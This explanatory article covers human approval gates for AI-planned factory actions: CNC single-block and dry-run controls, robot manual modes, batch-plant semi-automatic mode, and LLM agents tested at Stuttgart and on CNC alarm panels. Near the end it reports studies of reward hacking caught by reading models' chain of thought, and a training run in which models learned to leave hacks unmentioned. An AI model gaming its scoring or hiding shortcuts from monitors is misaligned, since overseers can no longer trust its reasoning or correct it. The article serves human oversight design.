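# Human Approval of AI-Generated Action Plans in Manufacturing: Step-by-Step Execution, Simulation and Explanation Before Machines Move

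## Stepping, dry runs and approval on industrial machines

Human approval of AI-generated action plans in manufacturing means that a person must accept what an AI system proposes before factory equipment carries it out. An action plan is an ordered list of operations with their parameters, such as running a conveyor forward for a set time, picking a workpiece from a given shelf, or heating a tank to a given temperature. Engineers now build planners from large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and have connected some of them to real conveyors and robot arms. A wrong command to a milling machine can't be undone once the cutter has gone into the metal. Some designers therefore put an approval gate before actuation, the moment when a command makes equipment move, heat, cut or open. Execution waits at the gate until an authorised person accepts the proposal.

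Engineers have measured whether plans are correct far more often than whether the people approving them understand them. One doesn't guarantee the other, because someone can approve a correct plan without understanding it, or understand a plan but not know the one fact about the machine that makes it wrong.

Long before language models could write machine programs, machinists, robot programmers and chemical-plant operators were approving them for execution one piece at a time.

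### How a plan reaches a motor

Factories arrange control in layers, which automation engineers usually draw as a pyramid. Planning software at the top decides what to make and in what order, and supervisory software below it turns an order into operations on particular stations. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the industrial computers that directly switch and read machines, are further down. The bottom layer contains sensors, valves and robot actuators, which *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1*, the 2025 edition of ISO's main safety standard for industrial robots, defines as powered mechanisms that convert energy into motion. To start a motor, for example, the planner picks an operation, a communication standard such as OPC UA carries the request to the PLC, and the PLC switches an output from 0 to 1.

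Xia, Jazdi and colleagues (2024), in *Control Industrial Automation System with Large Language Model Agents*, point out that the same switch from 0 to 1 means "motor on" at the field device, the start of a workpiece transport one level up, and the start of a logistics task at the production planning level. An operator who approves "start the logistics task" therefore also approves turning on a motor, even if the screen doesn't mention it. If the screen shows only "motor on", the operator may not know why the motor is being turned on.

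PLC programs usually also contain interlocks, which are conditions that block an output whatever the layer above requests. For example, an interlock can stop the spindle from starting while the door is open. Interlocks work the same way no matter who wrote the plan, and they don't depend on the approver being alert.

An LLM agent is software in which a language model chooses actions, calls tools to carry them out and reads the results. It sits near the top of this stack. In the system that Xia and colleagues built, the model receives text about its role, the equipment, the functions it may call and recent events, and returns a short reason and one function call. A digital twin, a software counterpart that stays in step with the real equipment's data, provides information for the model to read and functions for it to call. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial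 Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) divides the twin into "representation" (the current state and structure of the system) and "service" (functions that software can invoke to act on it).

Older automation follows fixed rules for foreseen situations, and the agent adds the ability to compose a response at run time. Xia lists two limits of the approach that affect approval: it depends on precise digital representations, and it still needs human intervention in safety-critical conditions. The first limit can make that intervention less effective. If the approver's screen draws on the same digital twin as the planner, a stale sensor value misleads both, and the approver provides no independent check of that value.

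### Single block and dry run on machine tools

A computer numerical control (CNC) machine tool cuts metal by following a part program, a text file whose lines are called blocks. One block might specify a straight cut, an arc or a tool change. The programmer often works at a desk, away from the machine, so the operator regularly receives a program that has never run on a machine.

Operators usually encounter stepping as single block mode. The Siemens function manual *Basic Functions* (2011) describes this mode as a way to check individual machining steps. The program stops after every block, and the user presses the start button to run the next one after deciding that the last one worked correctly. In this description, the user judges each block after the machine has moved. The operator can also read the coming block before pressing start, but if they miss a bad plunge, the tool will have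 cut it into the workpiece by the time the machine stops.

It is also not obvious what counts as one block. Siemens provides a version that stops at every line, including pure calculations, and a default version that stops only at lines that trigger actions. When cutter radius compensation shifts the path sideways to allow for the tool's width, the controller inserts extra movements. Single block stops at those too, so the operator releases some moves that no programmer wrote. Beckhoff's *Single step mode* describes a similar function in the company's CNC software, in which the operator releases each line while decoding and look-ahead continue uninterrupted, so the controller has already read past the line that the operator is considering.

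On the Siemens controller, a series of thread-cutting blocks is an exception: single block works there only if the operator has also selected the dry run feed. The manual gives no reason, but the likely one is that the tool's advance has to stay locked to the spindle's rotation, so a halt partway would spoil the thread. Some operations can't be stopped partway without damage, and a designer who divides an AI's plan into steps for approval will run into the same limit. The designer's choice of step size also determines what the approver can see.

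The term "dry run" means different things on different machines. ACU-RITE's *MILLPWRG2 User Manual*, for a milling machine control, distinguishes Single Step, which moves the machine one step at a time, from Dry Run, which moves it along the tool path at a preset speed with no material in place, and Graphics Only, which draws the tool's movement on the display without moving the machine. In HEIDENHAIN's *SW 54843x-02 User Manual*, for a lathe control, dry run is a quick way to reach the point where machining will resume. It runs every feed path except thread cuts at the rapid rate, and HEIDENHAIN tells users to use it only for "cutting air". Siemens's *Machine the workpiece* (2010) describes a dry run feedrate that replaces the programmed cutting speeds. It warns against machining a workpiece while this feedrate is active, because the changed feed can overload the tool and damage the workpiece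 or the machine. A dry run can therefore be more dangerous than normal running if a workpiece is left in the machine.

The same Siemens page describes a program test without axis motion, in which the controller still sends the auxiliary function outputs, the switching commands that accompany the cutting moves. The test is therefore not strictly a simulation, where the plan runs against a software model and nothing physical happens. Anyone told that a plan has "run in test mode" should ask which outputs were live.

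Workshops combine these controls into a routine for the first run. ETSU, a university in Tennessee, recommends that the programmer and operator work through stages of increasing complexity "(and danger)", starting with a simulator away from the machine if possible, then doing a dry run or single stepping on the machine. In Iowa State University's teaching module *CNC*, students first run the graphic simulator and fix any errors. Then they reduce feeds and spindle speeds together, set rapid travel to 5 per cent, switch on single block, and keep a finger near the feed hold button, which stops the axes.

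Iowa State University warns that the simulator finds errors in the code but does not show whether the operator has set the work or tool offsets wrongly, so the tool may still crash. Offsets are the stored numbers that locate the workpiece and the tip of each tool. A program can run flawlessly in simulation while the real cutter sits 40 millimetres lower than the controller has on record. CIMCO's *Run CNC Program*, a checklist from a maker of machining software, lists wrongly set fixture and tool length offsets as a common error. Simulation misses this error because it tests the plan against a model, and the error is a difference between the model and the machine. Operators slow the rapid travel and keep a hand on the stop button to guard against such differences.

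Under CIMCO's checklist, the operator may also return the feed rates to 100 per cent and turn single block off once a program is proven.

### Robots in manual mode

A robot arm can hit the person testing it, so its manual mode is designed primarily to prevent injury, and that person has to check the program. The 2025 edition of the robot standard, ISO 10218, covers automatic mode, manual reduced-speed mode and manual high-speed mode. *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes a selector that locks in each position and allows exactly one mode per position. The selector may use access codes instead of a key.

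Reduced speed means whatever speed the application calls for, up to a maximum of 250 millimetres per second. Matthias Umbreit, a member of the ISO robotics committee, reproduces this requirement from the standard's second part in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. A tool at the maximum speed still travels a quarter of a metre in the second it may take someone to notice, decide and react. The limit gives people time to step back or let go of a switch, but not to work out whether the motion was a good idea. In KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview from a year before the standard was published, the company's product expert Christian Leng welcomed a clarification that Class II robots, meaning all but very weak ones, must have their speed safely monitored during reduced-speed operation.

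The switch is a three-position enabling device. According to ABB's *Safety manual for robot* (2020), the robot can move only while the person holds the button in its centre position. It stops if the person lets go or squeezes past the centre, the two ways a startled hand may react. ABB makes the holder responsible for watching the safeguarded area and tells anyone entering it to bring the device along, so that control stays at a single point.

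Hold-to-run is a different function from the enabling device, though people often use the name for that device. ABB's *Operating manual* (2021) requires it in manual full speed mode, where the operator keeps a thumb button pressed as well as the enabling device. The operator can run the program continuously or step through it forwards or backwards. Releasing the thumb button immediately stops the arm and the program, and pressing it again resumes from the same position. Hold-to-run normally has no effect at reduced speed, but changing a system parameter can enable it. For robots in collaborative applications, the motors are on by default and nobody has to press the enabling device, so safety depends on other measures.

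Permission to go faster can also expire. Universal Robots' *Three Position* describes robots that need a configured enabling device and a safety password for manual high speed. If nobody touches the device for five minutes, the speed limits return to 250 millimetres per second. Approval software could work the same way, because a permission that expires when the person is inactive is safer than one that lasts all shift.

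Manual mode also restricts remote planners. An ABB manual, under *Work inside the manipulator's working range*, requires anyone working within the robot's reach to set the selector to manual. This activates the enabling device and blocks commands from a linked computer or remote panel. On such a robot, an LLM agent sending commands over a network cannot drive the arm while a person stands beside it holding the enabling device. Either a person loads the agent's program and steps through it from the pendant, or the robot runs in automatic mode and the approver watches a screen outside the fence. These two arrangements differ considerably in what the approver can see, hear and stop.

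### The semi-automatic mode of batch plants

Chemical, food and pharmaceutical plants make products in batches by following recipes. Their common reference is ISA-88, a batch-control standard that the International Society of Automation first published in 1995. A recipe procedure moves from one step to the next through transitions, which have conditions that must be met. For example, the procedure moves from filling to heating when the level is right, and from heating to holding when the temperature is right.

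ISA-88 distinguishes three modes for such procedures. In automatic mode, transitions happen without interruption as their conditions are met, and the operator can pause the sequence but not force a transition. In semi-automatic mode, each transition also needs a manual command. The operator can pause the sequence or redirect it to another suitable point, but cannot force a transition before its conditions are met. In manual mode, the operator can set the order of the steps and force transitions.

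Semi-automatic mode is the older control most similar to step approval for AI plans, and in one respect it is better than single block. The process moves on only if the control system confirms the precondition (what must be true of the equipment before a step may run) and the person decides to proceed. If a step requires a heated tank, pressing the button by mistake while the tank is still cold does nothing. In single block, the next block runs on the start command even if the wrong tool is in the spindle. However, semi-automatic mode checks only the conditions that the recipe engineer wrote down, and the engineer wrote them for a recipe already known at the plant.

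### Approving and vetoing

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out a ten-level scale for these arrangements in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated underwater machines. The scale runs from a human who does everything to a computer that acts and reports back only if it decides to. At level five, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level six, it selects an action and informs the human in time to stop it. When Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated the scale in 2000, level six gave the human a limited time to veto the action before the computer carried it out automatically.

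Level five and level six can look almost identical on a screen, with the same proposal and the same pair of buttons. But if the operator has walked off or the network has dropped the message, a level-five machine stays still, while a level-six machine moves. The main argument against level five is that equipment sits idle while it waits for an answer, which is a serious problem where a late action is itself a hazard, as with a reactor that needs cooling. For most cutting, lifting and conveying, standing still does little harm.

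Many systems mix the levels, and their makers don't advertise it. If an operator approves a twelve-step plan with one click and the machine then runs all twelve steps, the plan as a whole has level-five approval. After the click, a person can at most veto individual steps, and only while watching with a stop button in reach, like the student at Iowa State with a finger near feed hold. Vendors who write that "a human approves every plan" may mean only that someone approves the whole plan once before it runs.

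The older controls fit Sheridan and Verplank's scale awkwardly because the scale describes computers that select actions. A CNC controller in single block selects almost nothing. A programmer has already chosen the cuts, and the operator presses a button to release them. If an LLM agent replaces the programmer, pressing the same button becomes level-five approval in the full sense, because the computer chose the action and the operator may be the first person to look at that choice.

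### Step approval, simulation and the explanation gate

Current designs for AI plans use three arrangements, singly or together.

Under *step approval*, the system stops before every step and waits for an authorised person to approve it. A step is the smallest part of the plan that the system shows, accepts approval for and executes as one unit. The person therefore judges each step before it runs, whereas Siemens's single block stops the machine after each block has run.

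*Simulation* runs the plan on a software model of the equipment without moving the equipment itself. A person may watch the simulation, or a program may check the outcome and report whether the plan passed. Only a person who watches can learn from the simulation how the plan behaves.

An *explanation gate* blocks a command until someone or something has produced a reason or evidence for it, or until a person has reviewed that reason. The machine-tool controls have nothing like it. The closest equivalent is probably the permit to work, a signed form that sets out a maintenance job, its hazards and its precautions before a crew may begin. A gate that only requires a reason is much weaker than one that requires a person to review it, because software can meet the first requirement by generating a sentence that nobody reads.

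Each arrangement can guarantee a property, meaning that the property holds on every run if stated assumptions hold. Step approval can guarantee that no step runs without a button press, provided the software has no fault and commands cannot reach the PLC another way, but it cannot guarantee that the person read the step. Measuring how often people approve wrong proposals, a failure known as overreliance, requires experiments.

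Here, an operator understands a plan if they can say what it will do, why, and under what conditions it would go wrong. For example, an operator who understands a plan to mill the top of a casting flat can say that the cutter will come down at the left edge and cross the surface twice, that it does this because the holes drilled afterwards need a level face, and that the cutter will crash if it is longer than the stored tool offset.

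A list of steps or a simulation mainly shows what will happen, while the reason an AI system gives for an action addresses why. Neither usually covers the conditions under which the plan would fail, since a successful simulation shows only one case in which the plan works and a one-line reason seldom mentions what would defeat it. An approver needs to know those conditions in order to refuse a bad plan. The Iowa State warning about offsets gives an example in two sentences.

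### When an AI system writes the plan

A slow first run is worthwhile for a part program because the program will be reused. An operator might spend an hour stepping through it, then turn single block off, as CIMCO advises, and make five hundred parts. An LLM agent may write a different plan for each order or fault, and a plan that runs only once never becomes proven. People must then either keep stepping through every plan, which is slow and likely to dull their attention, or start trusting the planner rather than the individual plan. Trusting the planner takes much more trust, because a good record on last month's plans is only indirect evidence about today's.

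Designers can reduce this problem by limiting the AI to a fixed set of functions. The agents that Xia and colleagues describe call functions such as running a particular conveyor in a given direction for a given time, and an engineer can test each function thoroughly in advance. Only the order and parameters of the calls are new, so the approver has less to check, but two well-tested movements can still collide if they happen in the wrong sequence.

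The commands also now come from an LLM instead of an engineer. An operator who finds an odd move in a part program can phone the programmer, who may remember a clamp that stuck out on the last job. An LLM will answer fluently and at once, but its answer is more generated text and may not accurately describe what produced the command. Engineers misremember and rationalise too, so the difference is one of degree, but an engineer has usually seen the machine, can walk over and look at the clamp, and will have to face the operator again if the advice was bad.

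A batch operator in semi-automatic mode has typically watched the same recipe many times and knows how long the heating should take and what the pump sounds like when it is starved. Much of the operator's understanding comes from comparing the current run with earlier ones. A plan that an agent has just composed may have no earlier run, so the approver has to work out from the text or a simulation what they would otherwise remember.

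## Stuttgart: a stated reason with every machine command

Xia and colleagues connected LLM agents to a production system at the University of Stuttgart. The agents write a short reason before every machine command. A supervisor who had to approve a command would probably read the reason first and then have to decide how much to rely on it. The team published the prompts, the commands and human ratings of the reasons, so readers can check how often a sensible reason came with a wrong command.

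### Manager and operator agents

The equipment is a laboratory facility with modules for storage, transport, production and testing. Xia, Shenoy and colleagues gave it two kinds of agent in *Towards autonomous system* (2023). A manager agent turns a person's request into a sequence of skills, which are things a whole module can do, such as transporting a workpiece. Each module has an operator agent that breaks a skill down into operations for single components, such as a motor or a robot arm. This first version wrote its plan before running it. Xia reports that in a test with 50 tasks, 88 per cent of the plans ran without error and did what the user had asked.

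A plan written in advance doesn't change when a conveyor stops halfway, so the team's 2024 version lets the operator agents choose one command at a time as events arrive. In the 2023 version, a supervisor could have read the whole list of operations before anything moved, but now that list isn't complete until the job is finished. The supervisor can still approve the manager agent's subtasks in advance, but can approve the actual commands only one by one.

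The agents communicate through an event log, a shared list of timestamped lines. Each line gives the module concerned, the source of the message and a one-sentence description of the event. Each agent subscribes only to the events relevant to its job. A third kind of agent reads the log and writes a summary for the user. Anyone who based an approval on this summary would be relying on one model's account of what other models had done.

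The LLM's prompt contains its role, the equipment, the functions it can call and recent events. It also includes a standard operating procedure (SOP) for responding to foreseen conditions, and formatting instructions to write the reason before the function call. Xia and colleagues include the reason because it makes the system more transparent, gives the model more text to learn from during later training, and follows ReAct, a known prompting method in which a model reasons before it acts.

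The SOP is written in ordinary English. In the example Xia reprints, the agent must move a carrier from the entrance to the pick-and-place point and then look up where the workpiece is stored. Users can change the machine's behaviour by editing these sentences, without changing PLC code. This is convenient, but users can also change the behaviour by careless editing, and a supervisor who sees only the reason and the command won't know the procedure has been edited.

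### From a proximity sensor to a moving conveyor

The published examples include the command `conveyor_1_run('forward', 13)`, which runs conveyor C1 forward for 13 seconds. Before this command, someone has asked for a white plastic cylinder from storage, and the manager agent has posted the task to the log.

The sequence begins when BG56, a proximity sensor at one end of the conveyor, switches on and changes a signal in the PLC. A program called the data observer monitors these signals, matches the change to a rule, and logs that BG56 has detected a carrier at the infeed of conveyor C1. An engineer wrote this log entry in advance. The sensor registers only that something is near it, so "carrier" is the engineer's assumption. A stray part in the same place would presumably produce the same entry.

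The storage station's operator agent subscribes to this event, so the software adds the line to the agent's prompt and sends the prompt to the LLM. The LLM returns the command with the reason "Carrier detected at entrance, initiate transport to pick and place point". A command handler then parses this output, finds the matching service and calls it through OPC UA or, for robots, through the Robot Operating System. The conveyor starts, which adds a line to the log. Two seconds later the carrier passes BG56, which adds another. The agent then looks up the cylinder, finds it on shelf A_13 and calls the robot arm.

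In the published log, the detection, the function call and the start of the conveyor all have the same timestamp, 12:04:45. An approval gate would fit between the LLM's output and the command handler, and the conveyor would not start until the supervisor approved. A carrier can wait harmlessly on a stopped conveyor, but the situation can change while the supervisor decides, so a command that was right at 12:04:45 may be wrong a minute later. The gate should therefore check the log again after the supervisor approves, much as a batch plant's semi-automatic mode checks a step's conditions as well as waiting for the operator.

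The stated reason explains why the conveyor should run, but not why it should run for 13 seconds. It would fit a 30-second command equally well. It also omits what could go wrong, for example that something other than a carrier might have triggered the sensor. A supervisor who knows the conveyor can fill in these gaps, but one who doesn't will learn little from the reason that isn't already in the log.

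The arrangement is weak as an explanation gate. Xia and colleagues prompt the model to give a reason with each command, but they describe no component that compares the reason with the command or holds the command until a person has read the reason.

### What the 2024 test measured

The software recorded events and commands while a person operated the equipment by hand through its command interface. The team turned these recordings into 100 test cases, each with a full prompt, the correct command and a reference reason. The SOP covers the situation in 68 cases, and the other 32 involve unexpected events, such as a missing part or a failed sensor. The team counted a generated command as right if it matched the correct one, and human raters scored the plausibility of each reason from 1 to 5.

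The table gives the percentage of right commands and the average plausibility score for each model.

| Model | All 100 cases | 68 routine | 32 unexpected | All 100 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81%, 4.7 | 100%, 5.0 | 41%, 4.0 | 100%, 5.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 75%, 4.3 | 87%, 4.5 | 50%, 3.8 | 95%, 4.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 70%, 4.0 | 85%, 4.5 | 38%, 3.0 | 66%, 3.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | 65%, 3.7 | 63%, 3.6 | 69%, 4.0 | 97%, 4.9 |
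| Mistral-7B | 45%, 2.9 | 37%, 2.5 | 63%, 3.7 | unusable |
| Llama-3-8B | 37%, 2.8 | 53%, 3.1 | 3%, 2.2 | 96%, 4.9 |
| Mistral-7Bx8 | 29%, 2.4 | 34%, 2.4 | 19%, 2.3 | 45%, 3.1 |

These 2024 results are for models now several generations old. Current models would very probably get more commands right, so the relation between reasons and commands is of more lasting interest.

GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship model, made no mistakes on the routine cases but gave the wrong command in 19 of the 32 unexpected ones, an accuracy of 41 per cent. Its reasons in those 32 cases still averaged 4.0 out of 5.

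That average combines the reasons for right and wrong commands, which Xia and colleagues don't report separately, but we can calculate a minimum for the wrong ones. An average of 4.0 over 32 cases makes a total of 128 points. If all 13 right commands came with perfect reasons, they account for 65 points, which leaves 63 points for the 19 wrong commands, or about 3.3 each. If any of the 13 reasons scored below 5, the average for the wrong commands was higher, so GPT-4o's reasons for wrong commands scored above the middle of the scale on average.

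Qwen2-7B, a much smaller model, also averaged 4.0 for its reasons on the unexpected cases, but got 69 per cent of the commands right. A supervisor who judged the two models by how plausible their reasons were would have rated them equally, although GPT-4o was wrong almost twice as often.

In a 2025 version of the paper, reprinted in Xia's dissertation, the team describes a "strong, monotonic relationship" between the plausibility of a reason and the correctness of its command. The averages over all 100 cases support this, since every model that got more commands right also had more plausible reasons. The pattern doesn't hold for the unexpected cases, as the comparison with Qwen2-7B shows. A ranking of models is also of little use to someone reviewing a single command, who needs to know whether plausible reasons go with correct commands within one model's output. The published averages don't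 show this.

One wrong answer in the dissertation shows what such a supervisor might face. Conveyor C1 has failed to move forward. The correct response is to alert a supervisor, but the model, which Xia doesn't name, proposes running the conveyor in reverse for two seconds. Its reason is "Conveyor C1 failed to move forward, attempting reverse to clear potential jam", and the raters gave it 3 out of 5. Many people would try reversing a jammed conveyor, but this is a bad idea if the motor has failed or someone has a hand in the mechanism, and the stated reason rules out neither. With an approval gate, the proposal would at least have alerted a supervisor to the failure, as the correct command was meant to do, but the supervisor might simply approve the reversal.

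The scores have two weaknesses, which affect the result in opposite directions. Unexpected events often have more than one acceptable response, so some of the 19 "wrong" commands may have been defensible alternatives to the reference. Also, according to the dissertation, a high plausibility score reflects both a correct command and a justified reason, so raters may have marked a reason down because they knew its command was wrong. A supervisor on shift has no reference command to compare against and might find the same reasons more convincing.

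### Fine-tuning and the proposal for supervisors

The team then fine-tuned the models by training them further on examples of the task. GPT-4o rose to 100 per cent on both kinds of case, and three of the open models reached 95 to 97 per cent overall. Qwen2-72B got slightly worse, after the team ran out of computing capacity and trained it with a less demanding method. Mistral-7B stopped producing usable output.

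The team tested the models on the same 100 cases it had used to train them. GPT-4o's score of 100 per cent therefore shows that it could learn the answers, including those for "unexpected" events it had already seen in training. Xia and colleagues chose this test deliberately, because the machine mostly repeats the same operations and they wanted to know whether a model could learn them. In the 2025 version, they compare the training to programming. The result is useful in that sense, but it gives no evidence about how the tuned model would handle a kind of event outside those cases. Xia also warns that fine-tuning changes how a model responds to all inputs, including those it wasn't trained on, and recommends it only where the range of inputs is well known.

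Xia and colleagues propose using such a system as an assistant that suggests the next action for a human supervisor to approve, because an accuracy below 100 per cent could cause stops and errors. They base this proposal on the test of the models. No supervisors took part, so the test didn't measure how many of the 19 wrong commands a person would have caught.

If supervisors had to approve every command, the routine cases would give them little practice at refusing. With GPT-4o's results, they would see 68 routine proposals, all correct, for every 32 proposals for unexpected cases, more than half of them wrong. A designer could send only the unexpected cases to a person, who would then have a reason to stay alert. But this would require a way to recognise unexpected cases, and in the test the team had already sorted them.

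The dissertation, completed in 2026, repeats the 2024 figures and reports no new test of this system. Its table omits Qwen2-72B and Mistral-7B, the two models for which fine-tuning went badly. Xia acknowledges that the system has run only in a laboratory, under continuous monitoring, and that the dissertation does not assess it in a safety-critical setting where commands would run without human review. Xia leaves to future research both explanation mechanisms and how far operators should trust the agents.

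### Does the reason report what produced the command?

Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it reports what led the model to its output. A reason can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a model might write that it has detected a carrier when it is only repeating a command that followed similar text in its training data. While conditions stay normal, the command will be right and the reason will look fine. The difference matters when conditions change, because the supervisor has been relying on a reason that had no influence on the command.

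The Stuttgart output gives the reason before the command, which helps a little. An LLM produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on what came before, so a reason can influence the command only if it comes first. But the prompt also contains the log and the SOP, and the model can base the command directly on those, regardless of the reason it has written.

An engineer could test whether the model's stated reason affects its command by replacing the reason with a contrary one, such as "conveyor blocked, wait for supervisor", and letting the model continue from there. If it still runs the conveyor forward for 13 seconds, the reason probably had little effect on the command. Xia and colleagues don't report such a test. Their plausibility scores measure only whether a reason makes sense to a human rater.

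Fine-tuning makes the scores even harder to interpret, because the training examples included reference reasons and the models learned to write similar ones. GPT-4o's plausibility score of 5.0 after this training shows that it had learned to write the kind of reason raters expect, but not whether it used those reasons to choose its commands.

There is also good evidence that a model's written reasoning can be worth reading. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring instead of doing the task properly. During coding tasks, they had a second model read the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3-mini, which is the text it writes before it answers. They found that this could be far more effective at detecting reward hacking than looking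 at the model's actions and outputs alone, and that GPT-4o worked well as the monitor even though it was the weaker model. However, a chain of thought is usually much longer than the one-line reason at Stuttgart and gives a monitor more to work with.

Training can make this text less informative. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Dragan and Popa describe a Google training run that accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning about taking shortcuts. They use it to illustrate why Google doesn't penalise the content of its models' reasoning. The run was small, and Google did not use it for any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has the details, and Cheng quotes its main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026).

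During training, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of the number of hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

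This doesn't show that the Stuttgart reasons are unfaithful, since the team trained its models to imitate examples and didn't penalise them for admitting to shortcuts. But most factories will buy a model trained by someone else, and they won't know what pressures shaped its written reasoning. A model's design can matter too. A 2026 commentary, *anthropic has some alignment problems*, cites a report by The Information that OpenAI uses a technique called recurrent depth, in which a model does more of its computation internally before it writes anything. The technique can make written reasoning less faithful, although the report adds that this hasn't so far been a problem in practice with OpenAI's Astra model. A factory that upgrades its model may therefore get reasons that are just as plausible but less closely tied to the commands.

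It is safer to treat a stated reason as a claim to check. A supervisor can easily check "Carrier detected at entrance" against the log or the conveyor, but "Attempting reverse to clear potential jam" is harder to check because the log may contain nothing about a jam. A designer could require each reason to cite the log lines it depends on and have ordinary software confirm that those lines exist. This wouldn't make the reasons faithful, but it would expose reasons based on events that never happened.

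### Explanations built from a decision record

Another approach builds the explanation from the data actually used to make the decision. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes this for robots in places such as nuclear waste stores. Each robot makes its main decisions with a belief-desire-intention agent, an older kind of AI that works by explicit logic. The agent's beliefs are statements about itself and its surroundings, its desires are long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. Engineers write its plans in advance, and the agent chooses among them based on its beliefs. The robot uses machine learning only for narrower jobs, such as recognising objects in camera images.

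All the robot's information passes through one unit, which contains the agent and a component called the explainer. The explainer stores the sensor data, the beliefs derived from them, and which plan the agent chose and why. In one example, a wheeled rover is taking radiation readings among steel drums of waste. On its way from waypoint A to waypoint B, it detects an obstacle and goes to waypoint C instead. If the operator asks why, the explainer can answer using the stored belief about the obstacle and the rule against collisions.

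If the software works as designed, this explanation is faithful, because the explainer takes it from the same beliefs and rules that the agent used. It can still be factually wrong, for example if the vision software has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle. Luckcuck and colleagues therefore suggest that the rover could also show the operator an image of what it detected.

The design also lets people ask about actions that the robot hasn't taken. An inspector might ask why the rover can't go to waypoint X. The explainer passes the instruction to the agent as a dry run, which, unlike a machinist's dry run, executes only the decision logic. The agent tries to select a plan, fails, and returns the condition that blocked it. The explainer then tells the inspector that the waypoint is closer to a drum than the rules allow. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest using such queries to test safety rules before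 connecting the software to a robot.

Properties of this kind of agent can also be proved mathematically. For agents written in the GWENDOLEN programming language, a tool can check every possible run of the program against a stated property, such as that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal. The proof covers what the agent believes, and the sensors must still be right for the rover's actual position to match that belief.

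Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built the design they present, and agents normally need modification to support dry-run queries. A bigger obstacle for a system like the one in Stuttgart is that the method relies on plans someone has already written. For the 68 routine cases, software could point to the sentence in the SOP that applies. The 32 unexpected cases have no such sentence, yet they are the reason a factory would want an LLM. GPT-4o also made all its mistakes on those cases, so a supervisor would have no explanation from a decision record when one was most needed.

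The dry-run query transfers better. The Stuttgart agent receives everything as text, so an engineer can add an invented event to the log, send the prompt to the LLM and read the proposed command without passing it to the command handler. For example, the engineer can add a conveyor jam to see whether the agent will reverse the conveyor. This shows what the model does in that situation without relying on its stated reason. LLM output can vary between runs, so the engineer would have to repeat each query several times, and even then the results wouldn't provide the guarantee that a logical agent's fixed rules can.

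## Control panels: checking each step before a button is pressed

The Stuttgart agents call functions that engineers wrote for them. Many machines have no such functions, and people operate them through a panel with a screen, buttons and text boxes. An LLM agent can use the same panel by reading screenshots and clicking. The benchmark *IndusGCC* (2025) covers 448 real tasks in industrial software, from controlling robot arms to configuring production lines.

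An agent that works through the panel is still subject to the machine's interlocks. But it can reach every setting on the screen, not just a short list of functions that an engineer has tested. A controller also generally can't distinguish a software click from an operator's click. A rule that blocks remote commands while someone works inside the machine, like the one on ABB's robots, may therefore fail to stop an agent that clicks on the local panel.

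### An alarm code, a manual and four agents

Park, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a system that resolves alarms on CNC machine tools through the control panel (*LLM-based multi-agent system for autonomous maintenance process of machine tools*). It is meant to help operators who can't make sense of the manual. For example, the instruction for the alarm "G28 FOUND IN SEQUENCE" is "Perform the reference position return", which is useful only to someone who knows how to send each axis to its reference position, the fixed point from which the machine measures.

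The system has four agents. A chatbot asks the user about the problem and turns the answer into a goal. A solution finder retrieves the relevant passage from the manual word for word and breaks it into steps. An actor carries out the steps on the panel. A supervisor, also an LLM agent, decides which agent runs next. Most of the system runs on a local model, Qwen3, so that maintenance data stays in the factory, but the actor sends a screenshot to GPT-4 in the cloud to locate the buttons.

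For their test, Park and colleagues invented an alarm, A250625, and wrote a manual for it. The alarm appears when someone tries to run a program but none is registered on the panel, and the remedy is to register one. In the published example, the actor opened the program manager, created a program called "Test Program" with the description "for test", and confirmed, after which the alarm cleared.

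No axis moves in this procedure, so the test gives no evidence about steps that cause motion. The published steps also include no machining code. The alarm apparently cleared because a program now existed, but an operator would still have had no code for making parts.

The solution finder produced a correct sequence of steps in 76.6 per cent of test cases, and the actor found the correct screen coordinates in 23.3 per cent. Park and colleagues don't give the number of cases, but it may have been 30, since they timed the system over 30 runs and the percentages match 23 and 7 out of 30. They describe the coordinate failures as "occasional", although the actor failed more than three-quarters of the time. They also don't say whether the 23.3 per cent refers to single clicks or whole runs. If it refers to single clicks, and each click succeeds or fails independently, a five-click procedure would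 work less than once in a thousand attempts. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model would very probably find the buttons much more often.

### Where a person could approve

No person approves the steps in this system. The user describes the problem, types in any values the actor prompts for, and confirms at the end whether the task is complete. Once the solution finder finishes its list, the supervisor passes control to the actor. This is beyond level six on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because the user gets no request for approval and no set time to object. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the system still needs safeguards to block hazardous actions.

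When the actor stops to ask for a value, such as a program name, the user who types it agrees only to that value. This could be mistaken for approval of the actor's next click, which the user may not have seen.

An approval gate fits naturally between the solution finder and the actor, when the full list exists and nothing on it has been carried out yet. An average run took 183 seconds, including 140 for the actor, so a minute spent reading the list would make the procedure about a third longer. That seems a short delay for a machine that has already stopped with an alarm.

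However, the list at that stage identifies each button only by name. The actor looks up the coordinates later, just before it clicks, and this was the least reliable part of the system. An approver who reads the list could catch a wrong procedure but not a wrong click. To catch a wrong click, the system would need either a second gate that shows the screenshot with the intended point marked, or ordinary software that reads the label at that point and compares it with the approved name.

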